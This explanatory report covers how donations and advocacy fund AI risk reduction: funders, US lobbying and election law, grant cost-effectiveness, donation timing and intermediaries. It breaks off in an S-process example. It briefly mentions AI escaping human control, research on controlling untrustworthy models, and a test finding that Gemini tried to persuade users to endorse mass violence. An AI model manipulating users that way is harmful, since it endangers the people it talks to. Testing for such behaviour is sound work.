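# How Donations and Advocacy Shape Efforts to Reduce AI Risk

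## How money and persuasion reach decisions about AI

Many researchers, and the heads of several AI companies, have warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. AI risk reduction, the work meant to make such a catastrophe less likely, covers research on how to control AI models, advice to governments, and campaigns to win public support. Most of this work earns little revenue. Governments pay for some of it, and donors pay for much of the rest.

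Donors rarely control AI themselves. Frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) make the most important decisions, along with the lawmakers, officials and voters who can restrain or encourage them. A donation therefore has to work through several intermediaries before it can change anything.

### From a donation to a decision

Typically, a donor gives to an intermediary, an organisation or person that decides or advises where other people's donations go. The intermediary chooses a grantee, such as a university laboratory, a think tank or a campaign group. The grantee uses the money for work such as training researchers, publishing a study, meeting legislators or buying advertisements. If the work succeeds, someone with power over AI makes a different decision. A company might delay a release, or a legislator might amend a bill. Some donors give directly to the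 grantee, but the later steps are the same.

In an early example of this route, Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, gave $250,000 in 2019 to a summer programme that a few students ran as a side project near Stanford University. Coefficient was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, and its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The programme became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), whose first cohort under that name had five fellows. By the time of Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), MATS was running several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and reported that over 80% of its alumni worked full-time in AI safety and security, some of them at large AI companies and government institutes. These figures don't show what the alumni changed there or how many would have entered the field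 without MATS. The latter is a question of counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the donation.

The money expected from founders and employees of Anthropic, the frontier developer that makes the Claude models, may never arrive. The company listed its shares in November 2026, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offer price (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Associated Press). But the pledge is "voluntary, revocable", and its value rises and falls with the share price, as Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. Many employees who might also donate cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. They may also prefer other causes, and Pollard describes nonprofits in global health and animal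 welfare that hope for a portion. The field has already lost one large promised source of funding, the FTX Future Fund, which was the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange. It became a major funder within months in 2022 and stopped paying when the exchange went bankrupt that November.

An intermediary can delay grants or choose them badly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), through which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gives much of his money, had such problems in 2026. Ethan Ashkie, the chief executive of SFF's administrators, acknowledged delays, confusion and a backlash from some evaluators, and said that some applications which evaluators had recommended never went forward for funding. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of 13 funders, describes the episode. Coefficient Giving has tried to reduce delays by simplifying approval. A typical grant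 there now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator, and the organisation approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. Faster approval shortens the wait for grantees but leaves less time to catch weak proposals. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the September 2026 post that describes these changes, gives no measure of whether decisions have become better or worse.

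Even a well-chosen grantee may be unable to use the money. Coefficient believes that AI safety has more promising projects than people to work on them, so extra funds can go unspent or push up salaries. A less visible problem is displacement, the share of a donation that only replaces money another funder would have given. Suppose a donor gives $100,000 to a group whose budget Coefficient had intended to fill. The group has the same budget it would have had anyway, and Coefficient has $100,000 to spend on its next choice. The donor has in effect funded that next choice, which may be more or less valuable than the original.

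Good work can also fail to reach decision-makers. In its annual letter, Coefficient Giving described a "large" gap between a strong theoretical paper on using AI labour for safety and an actual funding plan. If a sympathetic funder struggles to turn research into decisions, a busy legislator with no prior interest will presumably struggle more.

The final step, the decision itself, can go the wrong way even after every earlier step has worked. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI-focused political committees lost in the November 2026 elections. Advocates who win a state law can also lose it to preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws.

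### How the funding grew

In the 2000s, very little money went to work on AI risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and the group that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turned to AI risk at about the same time. Both depended on a few sympathetic donors. Many of the people involved later joined effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and much early AI safety funding came from that movement.

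Tuna and Moskovitz entered this small field as new donors without a fixed cause. Tuna recalled in a conversation with Stanford PACS, a centre for the study of philanthropy, that most advisers told the couple to follow their passions, which did not help them much. They worked with the charity evaluator GiveWell to build a separate research and grantmaking project that other donors could also use, instead of hiring staff for their own foundation, Good Ventures. That project grew into Coefficient Giving. It began funding AI safety in 2015, mainly through training programmes and young research centres, when it lacked both talented people to fund and a clear strategy. It has since described those early grants as highly speculative.

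The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought AI risk to a much wider public in the same month that FTX failed. Governments then started to spend. The United Kingdom put £100 million into a taskforce in 2023 that became its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. Private giving rose more slowly at first and then very quickly. In 2024, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people, and helping new organisations start). It committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

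This growth surprised even Coefficient Giving, which had warned in March 2026 that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year because staff would spend time founding new organisations. Six months later it gave two reasons for moving faster. Its staff had come to think that transformative AI could arrive within a few years, and they expected many new donors. It argued that money organisations receive now is worth more than money they receive in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. This is plausible for groups that can already use more money. The argument is weaker if the main limit is a shortage of staff, since every group would then be bidding for the same people.

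The $1 billion counts commitments made in 2026, some of which cover several years, so grantees will spend part of it later. Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, was promised more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of the technology, was promised $68 million over three. Totals also depend on which grants are counted. Manifund puts Coefficient's 2025 giving at $409 million, while Coefficient's own figure is $351 million. The larger figure matches the sum of two Coefficient funds, $324.3 million from one for AI and $85.0 million from another for global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient's giving for technical safety research alone was smaller, at $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024.

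### Who pays for what

People who try to influence AI policy with money disagree about what the danger is and how to address it. They fall into four broad camps that overlap a good deal at the edges.

Funders of research and expertise make up the largest part of AI safety philanthropy. They include Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors. These funders pay for laboratories, tests of AI models, fellowships, and analysts who can explain the technology to officials. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation under the researcher Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Coefficient endorses no single theory of how AI will go well and prefers work that would help across many possible futures, which spreads the risk of being wrong. Critics who want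 firmer action reply that this approach also commits the money to a future in which companies keep building ever more powerful systems.

Those critics include the campaigners for a halt to superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed human ability across nearly all intellectual work. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Groups such as PauseAI spend money on protests, volunteers and meetings with politicians, and MIRI gave up most of its technical research in 2024 to work on communications and policy. They argue that nobody knows how to control a system much more capable than its makers, that research may not find a way in time, and that a ban would give researchers longer. The main objection is that a halt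 in one country may hand the lead to another, and an international halt needs inspection and enforcement that do not yet exist. Tallinn's priorities overlap with both camps, as he funds technical safeguards and also wants speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI.

Industry donors instead fear that regulation will slow a valuable technology. They want light, uniform national rules, and they support federal preemption so that companies don't have to follow a separate law in each state. The largest political committee supporting this approach is Leading the Future, whose major backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna. A related nonprofit, Build American AI, argues for the same approach outside elections. The case for uniform rules has some force, because fifty sets of obligations would be hardest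 for small firms to meet. Opponents suspect that the promised federal standard would be weak or would never come. Industry is also divided. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards and opposes Leading the Future.

A fourth camp thinks that talk of catastrophe takes money and attention from harm AI is already doing. After the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in AI development in March 2023, the researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell answered that the danger came from companies' conduct, citing exploited workers, data taken without consent and the concentration of power. People in this camp support audits for discrimination, labour organising and stronger rights over personal data. Funders of catastrophic risk work reply that the two concerns need not compete, and that some measures,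 such as requiring developers to disclose what their models can do, serve both. Whether they compete in practice is hard to observe, because it depends on whether a given donor would otherwise have paid for work on present harms and whether legislators have time for both.

### What US law lets each organisation do

Most of this money moves through US organisations, whose legal form determines what they may do with it. The main trade-off is that US donors can usually deduct gifts to a charity from their taxable income, but the charity must limit its lobbying and stay out of elections. Congress imposed the lobbying limit in 1934 and the election ban in 1954. The record of the debates is thin, but *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025) finds that legislators in 1934 disliked the idea of tax-deductible money paying for lobbying.

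| Legal form | Lobbying | Elections | Are donors' names public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity, or 501(c)(3) | Limited | Forbidden | Usually not |
| Private foundation, a 501(c)(3) with few funders | Heavily taxed | Forbidden | Yes |
| Advocacy nonprofit, or 501(c)(4) | Unlimited, if it serves the group's purpose | Allowed, but not as its main activity | Usually not |
| Candidate committee | Not its function | Runs the candidate's campaign, with a cap on each donor | Yes, above a small amount |
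| Super PAC | Not its function | Unlimited spending, but no gifts to candidates and no coordination with them | Yes, though the original source may stay hidden |

A charity can do only a limited amount of lobbying, so it matters what counts. Asking a legislator to support a bill counts, and so does urging the public to ask. An article that presses readers to react to a policy position can count even if it names no bill. The definition generally excludes nonpartisan research, testimony that a legislature has officially requested, and contact with executive agencies about matters other than legislation. A charity can therefore publish a study of AI risk, or advise an agency on a technical standard, without using any of its lobbying allowance.

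By default, lobbying must be "no substantial part" of a charity's activities, a test with no fixed number. Charities other than churches and private foundations can choose a numerical limit instead, under section 501(h) of the tax code. This choice is called the 501(h) election. Under the schedule in the Internal Revenue Service's (IRS) guide, *Measuring lobbying activity*, the limit is 20% of the first $500,000 that a charity spends on its mission in a year, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the remainder. The limit cannot exceed $1 million.

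A charity that spends $1 million a year may thus put $100,000 plus $75,000 into lobbying, or 17.5% of its budget. A charity that spends $5 million is allowed $225,000 for the first $1.5 million and 5% of the other $3.5 million, or $175,000, for a total of $400,000, which is 8% of its budget. The $1 million ceiling applies to any charity that spends more than $17 million, so one with a budget of $100 million can devote only 1% of it to lobbying. Charities can spend at most a quarter of their lobbying allowance on appeals to the public, which is $43,750 for the first charity and $100,000 for the second.

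A charity that exceeds its limit pays a 25% tax on the excess. If the $5 million charity spent $500,000 on lobbying, it would owe $25,000. A charity risks its tax exemption only if the IRS finds that its lobbying normally exceeded 150% of the limit over four years. These terms are fairly generous, yet Chung cites a 2012 estimate that fewer than 2% of eligible charities had made the election.

Private foundations have much less room to lobby. They owe a 20% tax on anything they spend on lobbying, and a further 100% if they do not correct the expenditure in time. But a foundation may give a public charity general support, and the charity may later spend some of that money on lobbying within its own limit. The IRS's *General support grants to public charities* gives the example of a charity that tells its funder it does a little lobbying on mental health law. The foundation owes no tax as long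 as it did not earmark the grant for lobbying. A foundation can therefore help sustain a charity that lobbies on AI, provided it gives up control over the lobbying.

Advocacy nonprofits can lobby without limit, even as their only activity. They may also take part in elections, as long as that is not their primary activity. The IRS judges what counts as primary from the facts of each case and sets no fixed percentage. It proposed clearer rules in 2013 but abandoned them after receiving a record number of public comments. Congress has since barred it from spending money on new ones. Donors to advocacy nonprofits generally cannot deduct their gifts, so giving costs them more than it would if the gifts were deductible.

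Donors can also fund election campaigns through candidate committees and super PACs. According to *Contribution limits for 2025-2026* (Stoetzer, 2025), a candidate committee could accept at most $3,500 from each person per election in the cycle that ended on 3 November 2026, with primary and general elections counted separately. Since court decisions in 2010, super PACs have been able to raise and spend unlimited sums. They may not give to candidates or parties, as the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* explains, or coordinate their spending with them. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, gave $500,000 to the super PACs around Public First Action, more than 140 times what he could have given to a candidate for one election.

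Super PACs must name their donors, but when a donor is an advocacy nonprofit, the nonprofit does not have to name its own donors. *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, showed how this worked at Public First Action earlier in 2026. The nonprofit had passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs. Its only publicly known donor was Anthropic, which had barred the use of its $20 million to influence federal elections, so the $5.5 million must have come from others whose names voters could not learn. The arrangement is legal, and Cohen told Transformer that it "seems pretty standard".

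Transformer contrasted this with Leading the Future, which disclosed all its donors. By late October that contrast looked less clear, because The Intercept had reported that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises The Intercept's findings.

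British and European rules differ from American ones mainly in how they treat elections. A UK charity may campaign for a change in the law if this serves its charitable purpose, and no percentage schedule caps what it spends on this. It may not exist for a political purpose or support a party or candidate. Other groups that campaign before a UK general election must register once they spend more than £10,000, and they face spending ceilings, so Britain has no equivalent of the American super PAC, which can spend without limit. The European Union leaves charity law and most election finance to its member states. Groups that lobby the main EU institutions disclose their budgets in a common Transparency Register. Since October 2025, EU law has required political advertisements to name their sponsor and has barred sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before a vote.

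## Estimating what a grant is worth before making it

A careful estimate of what a grant would change has five steps. The donor sets out how the money should reduce risk, estimates the probability of each link in that causal chain, subtracts what would have happened anyway, accounts for possible harm, and compares the result with the next best use of the money.

### From a causal chain to a comparison

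Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, publishes the first step for its grants. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes a $500,000 grant to FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests whether AI models will manipulate people. FAR.AI is developing tests for the EU AI Office, which enforces the European Union's AI law. For the grant to reduce risk, the tests must catch manipulative models, the Office must act on the results, and developers must then change their models. There is some evidence that developers will make such changes. After FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, Google cut the model's compliance on such topics by more than 50 percentage points.

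Founders Pledge gives no probabilities, so a reader can follow the reasoning but can't compare this grant with another. With invented numbers, a donor might estimate a 60% chance that the tests work, a 50% chance that the Office uses them if they work, and a 40% chance that developers respond if the Office uses them. The chance that all three happen is then 12% (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4).

Subtracting what would have happened anyway can change the estimate a great deal. Suppose a training course costs $200,000 and has 20 participants. A year later, eight of them work on AI safety, but five would have done so without the course. The course changed three careers, or 15% of the group, at about $67,000 each. A donor who credited it with all eight would put the cost at $25,000 each. The MATS figure of over 80% of alumni working in the field is also a total that includes people who would have worked in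 it anyway.

If the true rate is half as high, 7.5%, the course changes 1.5 careers on average and each change costs about $133,000. In a group of 20, the two rates differ by only one or two people, so a single course can't show which rate is right.

Some of those careers may also do harm. If one of the three people takes a job that speeds up dangerous capabilities enough to cancel out another's work on reducing the danger, the $200,000 buys a net gain of one career. Nobody knows how large this effect is in practice. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), a theoretical paper on how to pay for alignment research, points out that funders choose projects without measuring how much those projects also advance capabilities. For example, research on detecting jailbreaks, the prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, can help people write better jailbreaks.

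A grant can pass every other step and still fail the last one. If another course costs $50,000 for each career it changes, the donor should fund that course first. Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down good proposals for this reason.

### When another donor would have paid

Displacement needs a calculation of its own, because money that a donation frees up is rarely wasted. The formula is:

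net value = (1 − f) × value of the grant + f × value of what the displaced funder does instead

Here f is the share of the donation that only replaces someone else's money, and both values are for the same amount of money. The table applies the formula to the invented course.

| Participants who change career because of the course | f = 0 | f = 0.5, and the freed money achieves nothing | f = 0.5, and the freed money would buy 1.5 careers per $200,000 |
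|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3 careers, $67,000 each | 1.5 careers, $133,000 each | 2.25 careers, $89,000 each |
| 7.5% | 1.5 careers, $133,000 each | 0.75 careers, $267,000 each | 1.5 careers, $133,000 each |

In the bottom right cell, displacement doesn't reduce the value of the donation, because the other funder's next choice is as good as the course. If that choice were better, displacement would increase the donation's value.

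The charity evaluator GiveWell has applied this reasoning to malaria drugs for children. Its *The fungibility question* puts the chance that another large funder would step in at 20% in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and 65% in Togo. GiveWell also estimates that money displaced from the Global Fund, one of those funders, would do about 14% as much good elsewhere. With these figures, the formula leaves 83% of the programme's value in Sokoto and 44% in Togo, so displacement alone makes a donation in Togo worth about half as much as one in Sokoto. GiveWell's final estimates are further apart, at about 30 times the value of giving people cash in Sokoto and 11 times in Togo, because other conditions also differ.

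When a reader asked where the 20% and 65% came from, GiveWell replied that they were "necessarily subjective guesses". It has sometimes checked such guesses by finding out whether programmes it turned down got money elsewhere. AI safety funders could do the same with the projects they reject, at little cost.

A donation can also attract money, which makes f negative. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) describes a hypothetical charity that spends $5,000 on a life-saving pill, which leads a government to spend another $5,000. Together they save 1,000 lives, but the government's money would otherwise have saved 250. The charity therefore gets credit for 750 lives, at about $6.67 each. Each dollar the charity spends brings in one more, so f is −1, and the formula gives the same answer.

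Something similar may happen in AI safety. Many groups limit the share of their budget they take from one source, so a dollar from a new donor can allow a group to accept about another dollar from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Policy groups also gain credibility from donors who share their politics or come from their region. For such reasons, Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that Coefficient can usually offer outside donors grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the last and least valuable AI safety grants Good Ventures makes. Coefficient published no calculation with this range and was trying to recruit donors at the time, so the estimate is best read as an experienced funder's opinion. It also predates the rapid growth of 2026.

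Displacement also matters to fundraisers, because a charity adds more by winning money from a foundation that would have spent it badly than by winning the same sum from a careful funder. *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less* argues for this reason that charities pay too little attention to who funds them.

### The research-years model

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, commissioned a model to measure very different training and outreach programmes on one scale. The model's unit is the quality-adjusted research year, which is 2,000 hours of work on adversarial robustness, done now by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. Adversarial robustness means making AI models resist inputs designed to fool them.

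The modellers used weights to convert other kinds of work into this unit. They counted an hour of a professor's time as ten hours of a scientist's, and an hour of an engineer's or doctoral student's time as a tenth of a scientist's hour. Work on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model, counted ten times as much as work on adversarial robustness. Research a year from now counted 20% less than research today, because the modellers argued that early work does the most to shape a fast-growing field.

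*Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) starts from a simplified case in which a $100,000 programme reaches 100 researchers and gives each a 1% chance of working on adversarial robustness over a 60-year career. That yields 60 research years (100 × 0.01 × 60), or 600 per $1 million. The full model adds estimates of seniority, ability, topic, productivity and the chance of leaving the field. The results below combine that analysis with its companion, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*.

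| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at a major AI conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at the same conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| One year's funding for a talented scientist | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
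| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Five years' funding for a doctoral student | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

The social event ranks first for reasons that should make a donor cautious. It cost about $15 per person, and the modellers counted roughly everyone who stayed for more than five minutes. They assumed that the event shifted these people's research very slightly towards safety for years afterwards. Many guests were professors, each given a weight of ten, so the tiny shifts added up to 150 research years. The modellers warned that such events scale poorly, so spending $1 million on them would not produce 29,000 research years.

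The modellers guessed most of the inputs after what they called "a short moment of thought". Adjusting for delay, productivity and people leaving the field cut the estimates for the conference programmes about 14-fold. It cut those for the student programmes 20-fold to 70-fold, because students start their research later. The choice of topic weights mattered even more, since switching between two plausible views of which research is relevant could change a result more than a thousandfold. The model also counted only technical research, which was unfair to programmes such as Atlas that had wider aims, and the modellers had not discussed their figures with Atlas's main organisers. They recommended that future evaluators compare participants' research before and after a programme with that of a control group.

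Later estimates have mostly used narrower measures. Some evaluators have counted viewer-minutes per dollar for videos about AI risk, and others have estimated the value of donations to the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, a New York legislator. These measures suit their purposes better than research years would, but a donor can't use them to choose between a video, a candidate and a laboratory.

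### Giving now or later

The same grant can be worth more in one year than in another. Coefficient Giving prefers to give early so that grantees have time to prepare, and the CAIS discount rate gives a rough estimate of the value lost by waiting. At 20% a year, a dollar's worth of work done in two years is worth 64 cents today. A donor who waited two years would need to earn about 56% on the money to make up for the delay.

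The donations that may follow the AI companies' stock market listings are another reason to give early. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Only part of that would go to AI safety. Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, shows why an individual donor might give before such an increase. Suppose others will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and a donor plans to give $100,000 in each. Moving the second $100,000 forward would raise this year's funding by 9%, while leaving it until next year would raise next year's by only 1%. The charity could also use the earlier money to prepare for the later money.

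In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, William MacAskill and Tom Davidson, researchers at the institute Forethought, make the case for waiting to donate. They suggest that investments in AI could plausibly grow 10-fold to 100-fold. A donor could then spend most of the money during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly speed up AI research itself. By then, AI could do much of the work that charities now struggle to hire people for. MacAskill and Davidson think the case is much weaker for small donors. MacAskill also worries that it fails if funders can learn to spend large sums well only through slow practical experience.

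Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* proposes that a large donor spend 30–50% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, whereas MacAskill's draft suggested that they might spend about 5%. Its main argument is that other donors own the same AI shares. A donor with $1 billion might supply half of this year's funding, but other donors' shares could one day pay for about $100 billion of giving a year. If the donor waits for the $1 billion to grow tenfold, that future giving will also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion a year, and the donor's $10 billion will be only about 1% of it.

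This reply is strong if the other donors do give, but many of their pledges are revocable, and a patient donor will matter more if most of those donors keep their money. Manifund also has an interest in early giving, since it distributes other people's donations. A more basic problem for MacAskill and Davidson is that money may arrive too late to help. In a comment under a forum copy of *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a reader quotes the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who argues that by then people will either have lost control of AI or be succeeding with plenty of funding.

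Increasing spending quickly can lower the quality of grants. A funder that triples its spending has to accept proposals it would once have refused, and its staff have less time for each. Coefficient already describes staff time as its main constraint, part of a wider shortage of grantmakers. MacAskill and Davidson add that overspending may attract grifters or distort the field. If a rushed grant today does only half as much good as a careful one in two years, waiting is better even at the 20% annual discount, because each rushed dollar is worth 50 cents and each careful one is worth 64 cents after discounting. Comparing how Coefficient's 2024 and 2026 grants turn out would help show whether quality has fallen that far.

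Attempts to calculate the best rate of spending have reached different answers. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a model in which donors should never spend more than 5% of their capital a year, even if advanced AI comes soon. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) recommended spending at least 5% a year, and in some cases up to 35%. They thought the field was spending 3% at most at the time. In most cases their best schedule did only 5–15% better than spending just the interest, a small gain compared with the uncertainty in the inputs.

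A donor can spread grants over time. Ord (2014) argues in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that setting a field's direction and training its people are most valuable early because they pay off over many years. Work that depends on the details of future systems is better done once those details are known. That favours funding new organisations now and keeping some money for problems nobody can yet describe.

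When a small donor pays for a grant that a large funder would otherwise have made, the large funder saves money. *Calculating how much small donors funge with money* considers the possibility that the large funder won't spend those savings before human-level AI arrives. The second term of the displacement formula is then zero, and part of the small donor's money has in effect added to the large funder's unspent balance.

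### Long chains of guesses and rare successes

One objection to all these estimates is that a long enough chain of guessed probabilities can justify anything. A donor who gives each link in a six-link chain a 70% chance gets about 12% for the whole chain, while one who gives each link a 30% chance gets 0.07%, about 160 times lower. The size of a possible catastrophe makes the problem worse. A $100,000 grant with a one-in-a-million chance of saving 8 billion people would save 8,000 lives on average, at $12.50 each. If the chance were one in a billion, each life would cost $12,500. No available evidence could distinguish those two chances, so the donor can pick whichever supports the grant.

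The objection is weaker when a donor compares similar grants. Two courses for safety researchers depend on the same later steps, from useful research to safer AI models, so the donor can ignore those steps and focus on the cost of each changed career. This doesn't work when comparing a course with an election campaign, or AI safety with malaria, because the later steps differ.

Supporters of speculative grants defend them by appealing to hits-based giving, the idea that a few very large successes can make up for many failures. In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that Open Philanthropy, which he then led, was willing to fund work more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. In his example, spending $1 million to prevent 500 deaths with certainty is no better than spending it on a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. As historical examples, he cited the Rockefeller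 Foundation's funding of crop research that helped start the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's funding of the early research behind the contraceptive pill.

These cases show that large successes happen, but Karnofsky chose them because they succeeded. To judge whether such giving is worthwhile, a donor would also need to know how many similar bets failed. The defence also doesn't show whether a particular long shot has a 10% or a 0.01% chance of success. Karnofsky relied on judgement for that, and advised funders to learn a field deeply, consider the best and worst plausible results, and ask why other funders had declined. He accepted that funders would sometimes rely on friends who shared their views, and that they couldn't always justify a grant fully in writing. Both practices make it harder for an outsider to tell a good long shot from a bad one.

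A funder's record is a better test, although a slow one. If one grant in 20 succeeds, each success must be worth more than 20 ordinary grants of the same size. A funder with that success rate would still see no successes in 20 grants about 36% of the time. After 60 grants that chance falls to about 5%, so a donor who has seen no successes by then could reasonably start to doubt the funder's judgement.

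Nobody can observe a catastrophe that AI safety work prevented, so funders have to count intermediate results. Coefficient cites Cybench, a test of AI models' hacking ability that it funded. Developers and government institutes now use the test before models are released. Coefficient also cites Redwood Research's work on controlling untrustworthy models, which the UK AI Security Institute has taken up. It presents these successes without saying how many grants failed, so no one can calculate its success rate from these examples. To make that possible, it could record what result it expects from each grant, and how likely that result is, when it approves the grant, and later publish how often it was right.

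## Choosing who decides where the money goes

Few donors have time to work through such an estimate for every grant, so most let an intermediary choose. They then have to judge the intermediary by who makes its decisions, how long those decisions take, what the process costs, and how much of it outsiders can check.

### Who decides, and how quickly

At a staffed foundation, employees look for grants and investigate them full-time. Coefficient Giving has 217 staff, and 43 of the 119 who work on grants belong to teams focused on AI. Staff find most grants through their own research, but Coefficient also runs a few open calls and promises to decide on applications within three months.

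Donor advisers leave the final decision to the donor. Longview plans giving strategies for people who donate at least $1 million a year and moves most of its money by recommending grants to them. It also runs private funds for donors who give more than $100,000. Founders Pledge advises donors and runs its own fund. In the first half of 2026, it directed about $1.16 million to five AI projects. Its community of donors gave $200,000 of that, and the rest came from the fund.

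Donors to a pooled fund let the people who run it decide which projects to support. Astralis combines money from more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and spends it mainly on AI safety in Asia and Europe. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) depends largely on JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, and has made more than 150 grants since September 2023 to fill urgent gaps. The newest pooled fund, EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund, opened in August 2026 and supports individuals and young organisations. EA Funds lists its typical grant as $10,000 to $150,000.

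Manifund gives budgets to regrantors, individuals who award someone else's money on their own judgement. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants between April 2025 and June 2026, ranging from $50 to $200,000 and totalling about $2.0 million. Regrantors decide separately but often agree, and five of them gave a combined $365,000 to Forethought, about 18% of the total. Manifund publishes every grant, usually with the regrantor's reasons, and some regrantors disclose their ties to the groups they fund.

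BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, makes rapid grants of up to $20,000. Applicants fill in a 15-minute form and wait five days on average. By November 2026, BlueDot had made 1,181 of these grants, averaging just under $3,000. Light checks make sense for such sums, since 20 hours of investigation at $100 an hour would cost two-thirds as much as the average grant. BlueDot is also a second intermediary for Coefficient's money. Coefficient gave it $25.6 million over three years and, in September 2026, handed its own grants for people changing careers over to BlueDot.

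The table uses figures from Manifund, which is one of the intermediaries. Most intermediaries don't publish a fee, so the fourth column shows each one's expected AI giving in 2026 per full-time staff member working on it. A high figure means the process is cheap but staff have little time to check each dollar.

| Intermediary | Who decides | Time to a decision | Giving per staff member | What outsiders can see |
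|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Staff | Up to 3 months for open calls | $13 million | A grant database that lacks some of the largest recent grants |
| Longview | Donors, on staff advice | Not published | $11 million, based on a target no longer on its website | Few figures for individual funds |
| Founders Pledge | Staff for its fund, members for their own gifts | Not published | No figure | Amounts and reasons for its 2026 AI grants |
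| Astralis | Its own team | Not published | $8 million | Some grantees, but no totals on its website |
| AISTOF | Mainly its founder | Not published, but meant to be fast | $40 million | Individual grants for about 9% of its estimated giving |
| Transformative AI Fund | One full-time manager, with part-time advisers | 6–8 weeks, and longer at present | $4 million | No grants as of 1 November 2026 |
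| Manifund | Each regrantor alone | Often days | $4 million | Every grant |
| BlueDot | Staff | 5 days on average for rapid grants | $11 million | Running totals and an incomplete list of grants |

### How the S-process divides a budget

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has no permanent grantmakers. For each round, its funders agree on four to twelve evaluators, called recommenders, and a computer program combines the evaluators' judgements with the funders' trust in each evaluator. The fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations* explains that the S stands for "simulation". Participants can see how changing their inputs would change the grants.

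1. Each evaluator studies the applications and draws a curve for each applicant. The curve shows how much good the next dollar would do, and it falls as the applicant receives more money, because the most valuable work gets funded first.
2. The evaluators read one another's notes, argue about them and revise their curves.
3. The funder draws a similar curve for each evaluator, showing how much the funder values letting that person direct the next dollar.
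4. The program hands out the budget in small steps. At each step, it finds the evaluator whose next dollar the funder values most, and gives the money to the applicant whose next dollar that evaluator values most. Both curves then fall a little.
5. The funder looks at the result, makes any final changes and decides whether to pay.

A hypothetical funder has $500,000 to give out in blocks of $100,000. Two evaluators, Ana and Ben, score what a first, second and third block would be worth to each of three applicants.

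| | Laboratory | Policy group | Training course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10, 6, 2 | 7, 3, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Ben | 8, 5, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 4, 2 |

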